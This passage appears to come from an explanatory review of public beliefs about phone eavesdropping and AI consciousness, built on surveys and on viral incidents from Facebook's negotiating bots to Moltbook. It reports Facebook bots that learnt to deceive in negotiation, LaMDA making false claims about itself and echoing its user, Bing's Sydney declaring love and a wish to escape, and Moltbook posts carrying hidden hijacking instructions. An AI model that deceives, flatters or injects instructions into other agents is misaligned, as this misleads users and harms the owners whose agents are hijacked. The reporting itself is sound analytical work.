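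People who believed in eavesdropping told Segijn and colleagues that the ads came too often, too soon or for too unusual a product to be chance. Ana's matches could also come soon after a conversation, or be for an unusual product, by chance. If her conversations and ads are spread evenly over 16 waking hours, about three of the 46 matches will come within an hour of the conversation. For unusual products, if an ad has to match one of 200,000 specific items instead of 2,000 broad kinds, she should expect 0.46 matches a year, which gives her a 37% chance of at least one.

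Real advertisers target their ads, which makes matches much more frequent. Suppose they infer from Ana's browsing that 100 of the 2,000 kinds of product interest her, and they pick half of her 50 daily ads from those. Suppose also that four of the five products she talks about each day are among those 100, since people tend to talk about what interests them. Each of the 25 targeted ads then has a 4 in 100 chance of matching, so together they average one match a day, and the other 25 ads add only about 0.06. Without anyone using her microphone, Ana sees about one match a day instead of one every eight days. People who reject coincidence as the explanation may well be right that the ads aren't random.

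The results depend heavily on the numbers assumed. Scientific American's *No, Your Phone Is Not Eavesdropping on You* cites marketing estimates of 5,000 ads a day, which would give Ana more than 12 matches a day even if none of the ads were targeted. But such estimates are loose, and a person can't notice nearly that many ads. An advertiser could choose to use overheard speech for only a few of its ads, so the article is wrong to argue that if phones did listen, every ad would be for something its viewer had recently said aloud. Ana's example can't rule out eavesdropping either, but it shows that she would have matches to report whether or not her phone listened.

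She would also hear stories from other people. Together, 30 friends with the same habits should expect about 14 matches a year for very specific products. They are likely to tell her about those matches, and she will hear nothing about the hundreds of thousands of other ads they saw.

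## Surveys of how people think chatbots work and whether they are conscious

In a 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of respondents thought that a tool like ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If each person chose only one answer, about two-thirds believed that a chatbot passes on stored text. The model actually generates its reply one token at a time, even when it has run a search first.

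Some of the 45% who thought chatbots look up answers in a database were probably partly right. ChatGPT can search the web, and someone who has seen it list its sources would naturally choose that explanation over the script. But some chatbots rarely search for established knowledge, so the lookup theory is wrong for many questions about history or grammar. The script theory may come from customer-service bots, many of which do choose from prewritten replies.

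Searchlight also showed its respondents a list of theories. As with eavesdropping, more people may accept the database theory when they see it listed than would suggest it themselves. An open-ended question avoids this problem.

### Metaphors for AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and their reason for choosing it. From May 2023 to August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, but missed four months because of technical problems. They told participants that accuracy mattered less than how people were thinking. They discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's and ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

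Software turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then sorted similar metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers merged these by hand into 20. About one metaphor in ten fitted none of them. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Only 0.5% described AI as a thief, usually because it copies other people's work.

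Comparisons with a search engine or a library made up 14% of the metaphors. Adding all the comparisons with computers brings the total to 21%, less than half of the 45% who chose the database in Searchlight's survey. But a metaphor expresses only one idea, and someone who calls AI an assistant may also think that it looks everything up. One participant described the whole lookup theory, in which a computer stores data under keywords and retrieves whatever matches the question.

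Cheng and colleagues wanted to know how human-like the metaphors were, so they used a measure called AnthroScore. It relies on an older language model that fills in missing words. The researchers blank out "AI" in a sentence and compare the probabilities that the model gives to different pronouns in its place:

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) ÷ P(it)]

As an example with invented numbers, if the model gives "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.25 and "it" 0.11 for "AI is a teacher", the ratio of "he" and "she" combined to "it" is 0.55 ÷ 0.11 = 5. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.6. For "AI is a calculator", the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.80, which gives a score of about −3.7. The researchers counted every metaphor with a score above zero as human-like, no matter how high the score was.

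The share of metaphors that were human-like rose by 34% in relative terms over the period. A share of 25%, for example, would have risen to about 34%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine.

The metaphors also scored 41% higher on warmth and 8% lower on competence. The researchers scored warmth by measuring whether a metaphor was closer in meaning to words people associate with warmth or with coldness. The scale runs from −1 to 1 and the monthly averages stayed around 0.1, so the 41% rise amounts to a few hundredths of a point.

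A human-like metaphor is weak evidence that the person using it thinks AI has a mind. One participant compared AI to a "genius friend" who "doesn't have a high emotional capacity". AnthroScore, a measure of human-like language, also tends to count job titles such as "assistant" as human because people have jobs. AI companies call their products assistants, so some of the rise in human-like metaphors may come from people picking up the companies' vocabulary.

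### Metaphors and trust

After giving their metaphor, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their willingness to use it. Cheng and colleagues then tested how much of the variation in these answers they could account for, adding the possible explanations in stages:

| Information included | Share of variation in trust | Share of variation in willingness to adopt AI |
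|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity, month and frequency of AI use | .12 | .10 |
| The same, plus the 20 metaphors | .15 | .13 |
| The same, plus human-likeness, warmth and competence | .21 | .18 |

In the abstract, the researchers report .21 and .18 as the measure of how well metaphors and perceptions predict trust and adoption, respectively. But more than half of each figure comes from demographics, the month and how often people used AI. The metaphors and the three scores added .09 for trust and .08 for adoption, which is still a respectable amount from one sentence per person.

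Warmth and competence predicted trust about as strongly as frequency of use did, while human-likeness mattered less. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. People who called AI a thief also pictured something human-like but were especially unlikely to trust it. The kind of person people compare AI to therefore seems to matter more for trust than whether they compare it to a person at all.

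The order of the questions could have strengthened these links. Someone who has just written that AI is like a wise friend may feel she ought to say she trusts it. The design also can't show whether the metaphor came before the trust. A person could distrust AI first and then look for a comparison that fits.

### Two-thirds or one in six

Surveys that ask directly whether AI is conscious have produced very different figures. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 US adults in 2023 and concluded that two-thirds of them attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. The Sentience Institute, an American non-profit that studies attitudes to animals and AI, found in the same year that about one in five US adults thought at least one existing AI was sentient.

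Colombatto and Fleming asked people to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly has none) to 100 (clearly has it). A third of participants chose 1, and the researchers counted the other 67% as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings.

In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute asks people whether any robots or AIs that exist today are sentient. It defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report in *Perceptions of sentient AI and other digital minds* that in spring 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure.

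The AIMS question covers all existing AI, so people should answer yes if they think ChatGPT is sentient, or even if they think only some laboratory robot is. If that were the only difference between the surveys, AIMS would have found more believers than Colombatto and Fleming did, but it found fewer.

Nor can the choice of participants explain the gap. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the AIMS questions to two groups of Americans in late 2024:

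| Do sentient AIs already exist? | Panels run by Ipsos and other polling firms (1,099 people) | Prolific (1,510 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 11% |
| No | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) had used the 1-to-100 scale a few months earlier with 410 people, also from Prolific. Of these, 57% attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT by rating it above 1, whereas 11% of another Prolific sample thought sentient AI existed.

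The two Prolific studies used different definitions and different answer options. The answer format alone could produce most of the gap, because 99 of the 100 points on the scale count as attributing some consciousness. Someone who picks 3 to mean "almost certainly not" goes into the same group as someone who picks 95.

### The same opinions scored in two ways

Suppose 100 people answer both kinds of question about ChatGPT. Each has one settled opinion and reports it honestly both times.

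| Number of people | Rating from 1 to 100 | Answer when the choices are yes, no or not sure |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | No |
| 15 | 5 | No |
| 20 | 10 | Not sure |
| 15 | 40 | Not sure |
| 15 | 80 | Yes |

Sixty-five percent of these people attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT when measured by Colombatto and Fleming's method, and 15% think it is sentient when measured by the AIMS method. Both figures are correct, and the difference comes from the methods rather than a change in people's views.

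The same answers can be reported in other ways. The average rating is 21, but the median (the middle rating when all 100 are in order) is only 7.5. Leaving out the people who were not sure raises the share who say yes from 15% to 23%. If the pollster removes the "not sure" option and everyone picks the side they lean towards, 85% say no.

These people are invented, but their ratings resemble the real ones. In the 2024 sample that Colombatto and colleagues recruited, ChatGPT's average rating was 21.5 out of 100 and the median was 6, so many of the 57% who attributed some consciousness to it rated it 6 or less. Researchers could ask the same people both questions to find out how much of the real gap comes from the answer format.

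Another problem with the scale is that people can read its numbers in two ways. One person might choose 20 because she thinks there is a 20% chance that ChatGPT is fully conscious. Another might choose it because he is sure that ChatGPT has a little experience, perhaps like an insect's. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes the 67% as people who attributed "the possibility" of consciousness, while Colombatto told the student journalist McKenzie (2024), in *Tool or conscious entity?*, that they attributed "some degree" of it. The ratings don't show whether people were expressing uncertainty or a degree of consciousness.

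Low ratings also help explain how people can combine theories that seem to conflict. If Searchlight's 66% and Colombatto and Fleming's 67% applied to the same population, at least 33% (66 + 67 − 100) would think both that ChatGPT retrieves stored text and that it might have experiences. A person who thinks of it as a database can reasonably choose a rating of 4 out of 100 instead of 1, though it would be odd for them to be confident that it was conscious.

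### What AI researchers and the public expect

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) avoided some of the ambiguity by asking for probabilities. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults from Prolific and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, which covers both perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

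Some participants gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a given date:

| Date | Public, median | AI researchers, median |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The averages for 2024 were much higher than the medians, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, because a minority of people gave high numbers, as with the ratings of ChatGPT.

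The public's median of 5% is very close to the median rating of 6 out of 100 that Colombatto and colleagues found in people from the same website that summer. Yet Dreksler and colleagues concluded that the public thinks it unlikely that conscious AI exists, while Colombatto said in a University of Waterloo press release about the earlier survey that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Dreksler and colleagues' conclusion fits these numbers much better, because few people who choose 6 out of 100 would say they believe AI is conscious.

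Experts and laypeople also disagree less than the 67% suggests. Colombatto and Fleming contrasted that figure with specialists' view that current language models are very unlikely to be conscious. Most of the public seems to agree that this is unlikely, though laypeople are less likely than experts to rule it out. The researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' sample specialize in building AI, not in consciousness, and only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The invitation didn't mention consciousness, so a strong interest in the subject probably didn't lead them to open the survey.

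The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Other participants were given a probability and had to name the year by which conscious AI would be that likely. The public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, yet people who were given dates put the chance at only 60% by 2100. Researchers' median year for a 90% chance was 2100, while those given dates put the chance by then at 70%. People who had to name a year could not answer "never", although in a separate question the median member of the public gave "never" a 25% chance. These forecasts are better evidence that people expect the probability to rise than of when they expect conscious AI.

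The public and the researchers held clearly different theories about which abilities would require consciousness. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. The researchers were given the same list, and no more than half of them thought any given ability required it. A person with the public's theory who gets good advice about her marriage from a chatbot can decide that the chatbot feels something, that the advice wasn't really therapy, or that her theory was wrong.

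The public and the researchers both gave a median chance of 60% that anyone would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience. Before giving such a system any moral consideration, the public wanted to be about 67% confident that it had subjective experience, and the researchers 65%. Both groups' estimates of the chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 were far below those levels.

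### Sentience, consciousness and awareness

Surveys that use different words partly measure different beliefs. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience to include perception, so someone who thinks a robot with a camera really sees could say that it has such experience. The same person might still answer no to the AIMS question, which is about experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may become more sceptical when a question stresses pleasure and pain.

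*Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four studies in which 719 British participants read short descriptions of humans and machines that responded to their surroundings with low, medium or high sensitivity. Participants attributed more awareness to both humans and machines when the responses described were more sensitive. But when participants rated awareness and consciousness side by side, the machines' awareness ratings reached a ceiling.

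One plausible explanation is that people use "aware" loosely when it is the only word available. They may call a machine aware because it notices an obstacle, but apply the word more strictly when "conscious" appears next to it, because they realise the question might be about an inner life. A poll that asked only about awareness would then find more believers than one that asked about both. The British studies show how judgements shift, but they don't estimate how many Britons think chatbots are conscious. American survey results can't fill that gap, since Segijn and colleagues found large differences between countries in the belief that phones listen.

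Some survey questions are too broad to measure beliefs about AI. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 Americans agreed that non-human entities, "e.g., animals, nature, or robots", experience feelings. Anyone who thinks dogs can be happy should agree, whatever they think of robots. The 68% is almost identical to Colombatto and Fleming's 67%, so readers could mistake one for confirmation of the other.

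| Survey | Subject of the question | What people judged | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | ChatGPT | Conscious experience | 1 to 100 | 67% above 1 |
| AIMS, 2023 | Any existing robot or AI | Positive and negative experiences | Yes, no, not sure | 18.8% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues, public sample | Any AI system in 2024 | Experience from a single point of view | Probability | Median 5% |
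| Verasight | Animals, nature or robots | Feelings | Seven levels of agreement | 68% agree |

In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 38% answered "not sure." Some may not know what existing AI can do, and others may not have understood the question. Some have probably thought about it and concluded that nobody knows, which is defensible since scholars disagree about what consciousness requires. Headlines reporting that 17% said yes, or that 83% do not believe AI is sentient, do not mention this group.

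A single question about sentience also doesn't show what kind of mind people are imagining. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 Americans to rate language models on 14 capacities. They found three groups of capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together: rational thinking, friendliness and respect for human values; having one's own goals and motives and seeking power; and emotions and feelings.

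A person can therefore think that a language model wants power but doubt that it feels anything. "Self-awareness" did not fit clearly into any of the three groups, perhaps because some people take it to mean a feeling and others a skill. Most people credit a chatbot with intelligence far more readily than with experience. Participants in a study by Colombatto and colleagues gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for capacities such as memory and reasoning, and 12 for states such as happiness and fear.

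Anthis and colleagues found that Americans rated language models lower on emotions and feelings than they rated AI in general. Some people who say that sentient AI exists may therefore be thinking of a humanoid robot, or something they suspect a company is hiding, rather than the chatbot on their phone.

### Whether the belief has spread

The AIMS survey is the best source on change over time because the Sentience Institute has asked a new sample the same questions in each wave. The institute surveyed 1,232 adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that the share who thought some existing AI was sentient was 18% in 2021 and 17% in 2026.

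With samples of this size, the true change could be anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about two. That rules out a large increase over the five years in which chatbots became an everyday product. In the first wave, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly one in five Americans already believed in sentient AI. Hardly any of them had talked to a modern chatbot, so most cannot have got the idea from talking to chatbots. Films, robots and voice assistants are likelier sources. A few respondents also say yes to almost any survey question.

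Opposite changes in opinion could cancel out in the total. Talking to a chatbot may have convinced some people and led others to stop believing. AIMS surveys different people in each wave, so it can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

Ratings of AI's feelings have changed more than belief in its sentience. From 2021 to 2023, Americans became modestly more inclined to say that AI experiences emotions and has feelings, but by 2026 their ratings had fallen back to the 2021 level. In its 2023 results, the Sentience Institute found statistically significant changes in only nine of 93 measures. Perception of mind was one of the nine, but mainly because more people thought AI could think analytically.

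This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants described AI in increasingly human terms. One reason is timing, since the metaphors were collected from May 2023 to August 2024, starting while the second AIMS wave was under way and ending before the third. The tendency to see feelings in AI could have kept rising for a while and then dropped after August 2024.

But the two results could both be right for the same months, because AIMS asks people outright whether AI has feelings, while Cheng and colleagues inferred human-likeness from the comparisons people chose. Someone who used ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023 and as a maths tutor in 2024 might well change her metaphor from a search engine to a teacher, even if her opinion about whether it feels anything stayed the same. The metaphors are probably a better guide to what people use AI for, and AIMS is probably a better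 guide to whether they think it has an inner life.

Another possibility is that Prolific users were changing in a way the wider public was not. Prolific users are unusually familiar with AI. In the 2024 comparison by Pauketat and colleagues, 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Cheng and colleagues checked that their participants matched the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but Pauketat and colleagues found that demographics explained little of the gap between their two samples.

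In Colombatto and Fleming's sample, people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. But national figures have stayed level or fallen since 2023 despite huge growth in use, which suggests that using a chatbot does not make people think it is conscious. The share of people who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating rose from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024, although the second survey included an extra task and neither sample was large.

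The simplest explanation that reconciles these findings is that people inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy talking to it and so use it more. Early enthusiasts may also have differed from people who started using it later because their employer or school expected it. Or using ChatGPT may encourage people to believe it has a mind while something else weakens that belief. The Sentience Institute found that Americans became more worried about AI over the same five years and felt less socially connected to it. In the 2023 survey by Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, people who saw AI as a threat tended to attribute less mind to language models. Fear might lead people to deny that AI has feelings, or people who see only a machine might find it more frightening. Surveying the same people every year could show which change came first.

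## Viral incidents and what they did to public belief

News stories may also change what people think about AI. Between the AIMS surveys of late 2021 and spring 2023, a Google engineer announced that a chatbot was sentient, and Microsoft's Bing told a journalist that it loved him. Millions of people probably know some version of these stories, but often one that leaves out the details that explain what happened.

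### Facebook's negotiating bots

In June 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues published *Deal or No Deal?*, which described chatbots they had trained at Facebook to haggle over books, hats and balls. They first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The model then practised against another bot, and training adjusted its weights to favour whatever had earned it a higher score.

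The score did not reward good English, and when the researchers let both bots change during practice, the bots drifted away from human language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives an example in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly that the bot would take three items and leave the rest. Because of this drift, the researchers kept one bot fixed and adjusted only the other. They also returned to the human dialogues after every four rounds of adjustment.

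Weeks after Facebook's paper on negotiating bots came out, the Telegraph ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said that "things got out of hand". An Australian television channel called it an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) found that some outlets had reported a reprogramming as a shutdown. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and people couldn't read the shorthand the bots had developed.

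The popular version encouraged the theory that AI systems plot in secret until frightened engineers shut them down. Another result in the paper might have worried people more. The model sometimes feigned interest in an item worthless to it so that it could later concede the item, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive". The headlines were about the gibberish instead, which the researchers already knew how to prevent.

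### The Portland recording

In May 2018 the television station KIRO 7 interviewed a woman from Portland, Oregon, who gave only her first name, Danielle. Her family had Amazon devices in every room. One of her husband's employees phoned from Seattle and told the couple to unplug the devices because someone was hacking them. He had received a recording of the couple talking about hardwood floors at home.

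Amazon's explanation was that the Echo had misheard the conversation four times in a row:

1. It mistook a word for "Alexa".
2. It mistook later words for a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud who the message was for, and matched what it heard next to a name in the contact list.
4. It asked aloud whether the name was right, and thought it heard "right".

Danielle said the speaker had not told her it was about to send anything. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement, but Amazon accepted that the speaker had sent a private conversation by mistake.

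Amazon also called the case extremely rare. Even an extremely rare fault was likely to happen to somebody with enough speakers in use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 million households each have one misactivation a day, and that each of the other three mistakes happens one time in a thousand. The whole chain would then follow one misactivation in a billion, or happen in about seven households a year. A fault that hardly any owner will experience can therefore still supply a steady flow of news stories.

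NPR (2018) opened the story by asking if listeners wondered whether their speaker was "always listening". The Washington Post's *Hey Alexa, come clean about how much you’re really recording us* (2018) reported that the story had gone viral among Echo owners and critics of the devices, and described the recipient as a "random contact". The recipient was someone the family knew, but the word "random" makes it sound as if the recording could have gone to a stranger.

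The recording was evidence of a misactivation and had nothing to do with advertising. But Danielle told KIRO 7 that she and her husband used to joke that the devices were listening to them. People who already half believe this could easily take the recording as proof, without distinguishing accidental recording from deliberate listening for advertising.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine's job at Google included testing LaMDA, an unreleased system for building chatbots, for hate speech. He came to believe that LaMDA was a person. Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that he reached this conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and then tried to run experiments to prove it. Google reviewed his evidence and rejected it. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and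 he decided to go public.

Lemoine's main evidence was a transcript that, according to *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), he and a colleague made by joining several chats together and editing some of their own questions, but none of LaMDA's answers. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed. Language models often go along with a user's assumptions, so this agreement is very weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient or wanted people to know it.

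Some of LaMDA's answers were plainly false. It said it meditated every day and enjoyed time with friends and family. It had also talked about being in a classroom, and Lemoine told it he knew that had never happened. He accepted its explanation that it was trying to empathise, and kept treating its statements about its feelings as evidence.

When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it gave her the answer she wanted to hear. If he was right, its answers to him may also have been shaped by what he wanted to hear.

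After reports that Lemoine had hired a lawyer for LaMDA, he said that he had only made introductions and that LaMDA had retained the lawyer itself (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google had fired him by the end of July (Prater, 2022, *Google's AI chatbot*). Even Anthis and colleagues, who run the AIMS survey, write that arguing for LaMDA's sentience "led to his termination", without mentioning confidentiality. Someone who hears only that version could suspect that Google fired him to silence him about what he had seen.

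Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted in February that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the Google executives who dismissed Lemoine's claims, had just argued in The Economist that neural networks were moving towards consciousness. So people who took the possibility of AI consciousness seriously that summer were not necessarily trusting one engineer over every expert.

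### Bing's "Sydney"

On 14 February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to the chatbot in Microsoft's new version of Bing, which used technology from OpenAI. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) includes the transcript. Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the dark part of the personality that people repress. Bing replied that it didn't know whether it had one. Roose asked it to try to tap into the feeling and to be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing said that what followed was "not the real me", then described what it would feel if it had a shadow self, including "I want to be alive."

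The New York Times put those words in the headline of the transcript, without the "if". Fortune (2023) likewise reported that the chatbot had said "it wanted to escape its search-engine confines". An earlier Fortune article (2023), published the day after Roose's column, described Bing as "continually professing adoration for its users", although the example it gave was Roose.

Roose's questions do not explain everything Bing said. About an hour into the conversation, Bing said its name was Sydney and told him, without being asked, that it loved him. It kept returning to this even after he changed the subject to buying a rake. Microsoft offered a partial explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the product's first week. It said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand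 Large Language Models through Improv*, compares the exchange to improvised theatre. Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose he didn't know why Bing had declared its love.

Roose knew that the model predicted words, and he had rolled his eyes at Lemoine's credulity the year before. He told readers that Sydney was not sentient, but also that he had trouble sleeping after the conversation, which makes a better story than the explanation. Understanding how a chatbot works evidently does not prevent a strong reaction to it.

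### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with little supervision. People could watch, but only agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents had discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion based on crustaceans and proposed a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and one science website warned of a "total purge" of humanity.

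The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). People could also post as any agent, and Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders could change existing posts. Another researcher investigated three of the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Kahn reports that the researcher linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

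Li tried to work out which accounts had a person behind their posts. The software that ran the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post on a fairly steady schedule. Li measured how steady each account was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average:

V = standard deviation of gaps ÷ average gap

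Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The average gap is 4 hours, and V, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average, is about 0.2. Another agent posts after gaps of 6, 12 and 18 minutes, then 9 hours, then 10.4 hours. Its gaps also average 4 hours, but V is above 1, which suggests that somebody prompted a burst of posts and then left. Li classed accounts with V below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. None of the six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent.

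This test is indirect, because an irregular schedule could also come from an unreliable computer. Li looked for support in a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts. Li had also expected promotional language and similar signs of human involvement to be more common in irregular accounts, but they were not. The traced screenshots are stronger evidence of human involvement, but there are only three.

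AI agents that post on Moltbook without prompting may still be following a script. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of the site as "more puppetry than autonomy", because people set up the agents and write their instructions. More than a third of the messages in the first three and a half days were exact copies of viral templates, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). The excitement was also brief. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that weekly active agents peaked at nearly 124,000, then fell more than tenfold.

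Kahn attributes the talk of secret channels to language models learning from science fiction and from human forums, where people often ask to talk in private. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the Facebook bots, added that the models had no doubt also learned from coverage of his experiment. He called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Neither traced a particular post to that coverage, but the idea is plausible. If it is right, a false story about bots in 2017 helped produce the posts that alarmed people in 2026.

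People had reason to worry about Moltbook, because the agents could act on their owners' computers and 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. Disconnecting an agent would have been sensible, even if its owner did so out of a mistaken fear of a robot uprising.

### How the popular versions spread

A vivid story like "The speaker sent our conversation to someone in Seattle" is easier to remember and repeat than a count of misactivations per hour. In interviews with Lau and colleagues, non-users of smart speakers cited stories of hacked baby monitors as a reason for not using one. But they may have decided against the speaker first and remembered the hacking when asked why.

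The surveys by Segijn and colleagues suggest that hearsay from friends influences belief in eavesdropping more than the news does. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because a friend may be repeating a news story.

In many laboratory experiments, people rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Corrections can also repeat a claim. The Register's 2017 rebuttal included "Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?" in its headline, so a reader who scrolled past would have seen the claim again. This evidence does not show how much repetition contributed to belief in these stories. Unlike Lemoine's claim, the statements in such experiments usually are not accompanied by denials from many experts.

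Some people spread these stories for money. Marketers were behind the Moltbook screenshots, and speculators drove up the price of a related cryptocurrency by 1,800%. Li links the rise to the idea that the machines were sentient.

The number of times a story is shared is also a poor measure of how many people believe it. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes ironic attributions of mental states, like those people make to characters in a novel, from sincere ones. Lemoine was clearly sincere, because he risked his job. Someone who forwards a post about the crustacean religion may only find it funny.

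### Mind language in the news

Journalists can also suggest a theory of AI through their choice of verbs. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, all published within six months of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, before or after. They used software to label AI's role in each sentence that mentioned it. For example, AI is the thinker in "AI thinks she'll look like this at 50" and the speaker in "the AI said".

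| Measure | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Sampled danger sentences in which AI was the source of the danger, according to two readers | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Sentences with AI in a human-like role, such as thinker or speaker | 190 (3.22%) | 1,011 (2.33%) |

Mind language became less common as a share of sentences about AI, but far more common in the news as a whole. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that general news readers would therefore see it more often than before, even though people who read only about AI would see it less.

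Much of the fall in the share came from the decline of a single cliché. In the summer of 2022, news sites ran many articles on what "AI thinks" celebrities will look like when they are old. The two readers put 42 and 48 of the 190 earlier sentences in this category, and 11 and 17 of a sample of 200 later ones. Without these sentences, the share falls only from about 2.5% to 2.2%, based on the average of the two readers' counts.

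The two readers agreed on how human-like a sentence was only 65% of the time for the earlier period and 59.5% for the later one. The reader trained in computer science more often saw an ordinary technical term, such as "machine learning", where the social scientist saw a human quality. Newspaper readers may well differ in the same way. Most of the growth was in practical phrases such as "we asked AI", which a journalist can use without thinking of AI as a person.

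The study also can't show how any single incident changed the language. Its "before" period began on 31 May 2022, so it includes Lemoine's story, and one of the study's examples of mind language, a remark about the soul, is a line from his LaMDA transcript. The "after" period includes Sydney. A difference between the two periods could therefore reflect either incident or anything else that changed when ChatGPT appeared.

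### Whether incidents change what people believe

The AIMS survey is good evidence that these stories did not have a large and lasting effect on whether Americans believe AI is sentient. Its first wave ended about six months before Lemoine went public, and its second began in April 2023, after Sydney. The share who thought some existing AI was sentient did not change significantly between the two waves, and it was still about the same in 2026, after Moltbook.

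The survey could easily have missed a short-lived effect. Suppose Lemoine's story raised the share by seven percentage points in June 2022, and half of the remaining increase wore off each month. By April 2023, less than a hundredth of a point would have remained. The survey could also have missed a small lasting effect. If 30% of Americans followed the story and it convinced one in ten of them, the share would rise by three points, which is hard to tell from chance in samples of about 1,200 people.

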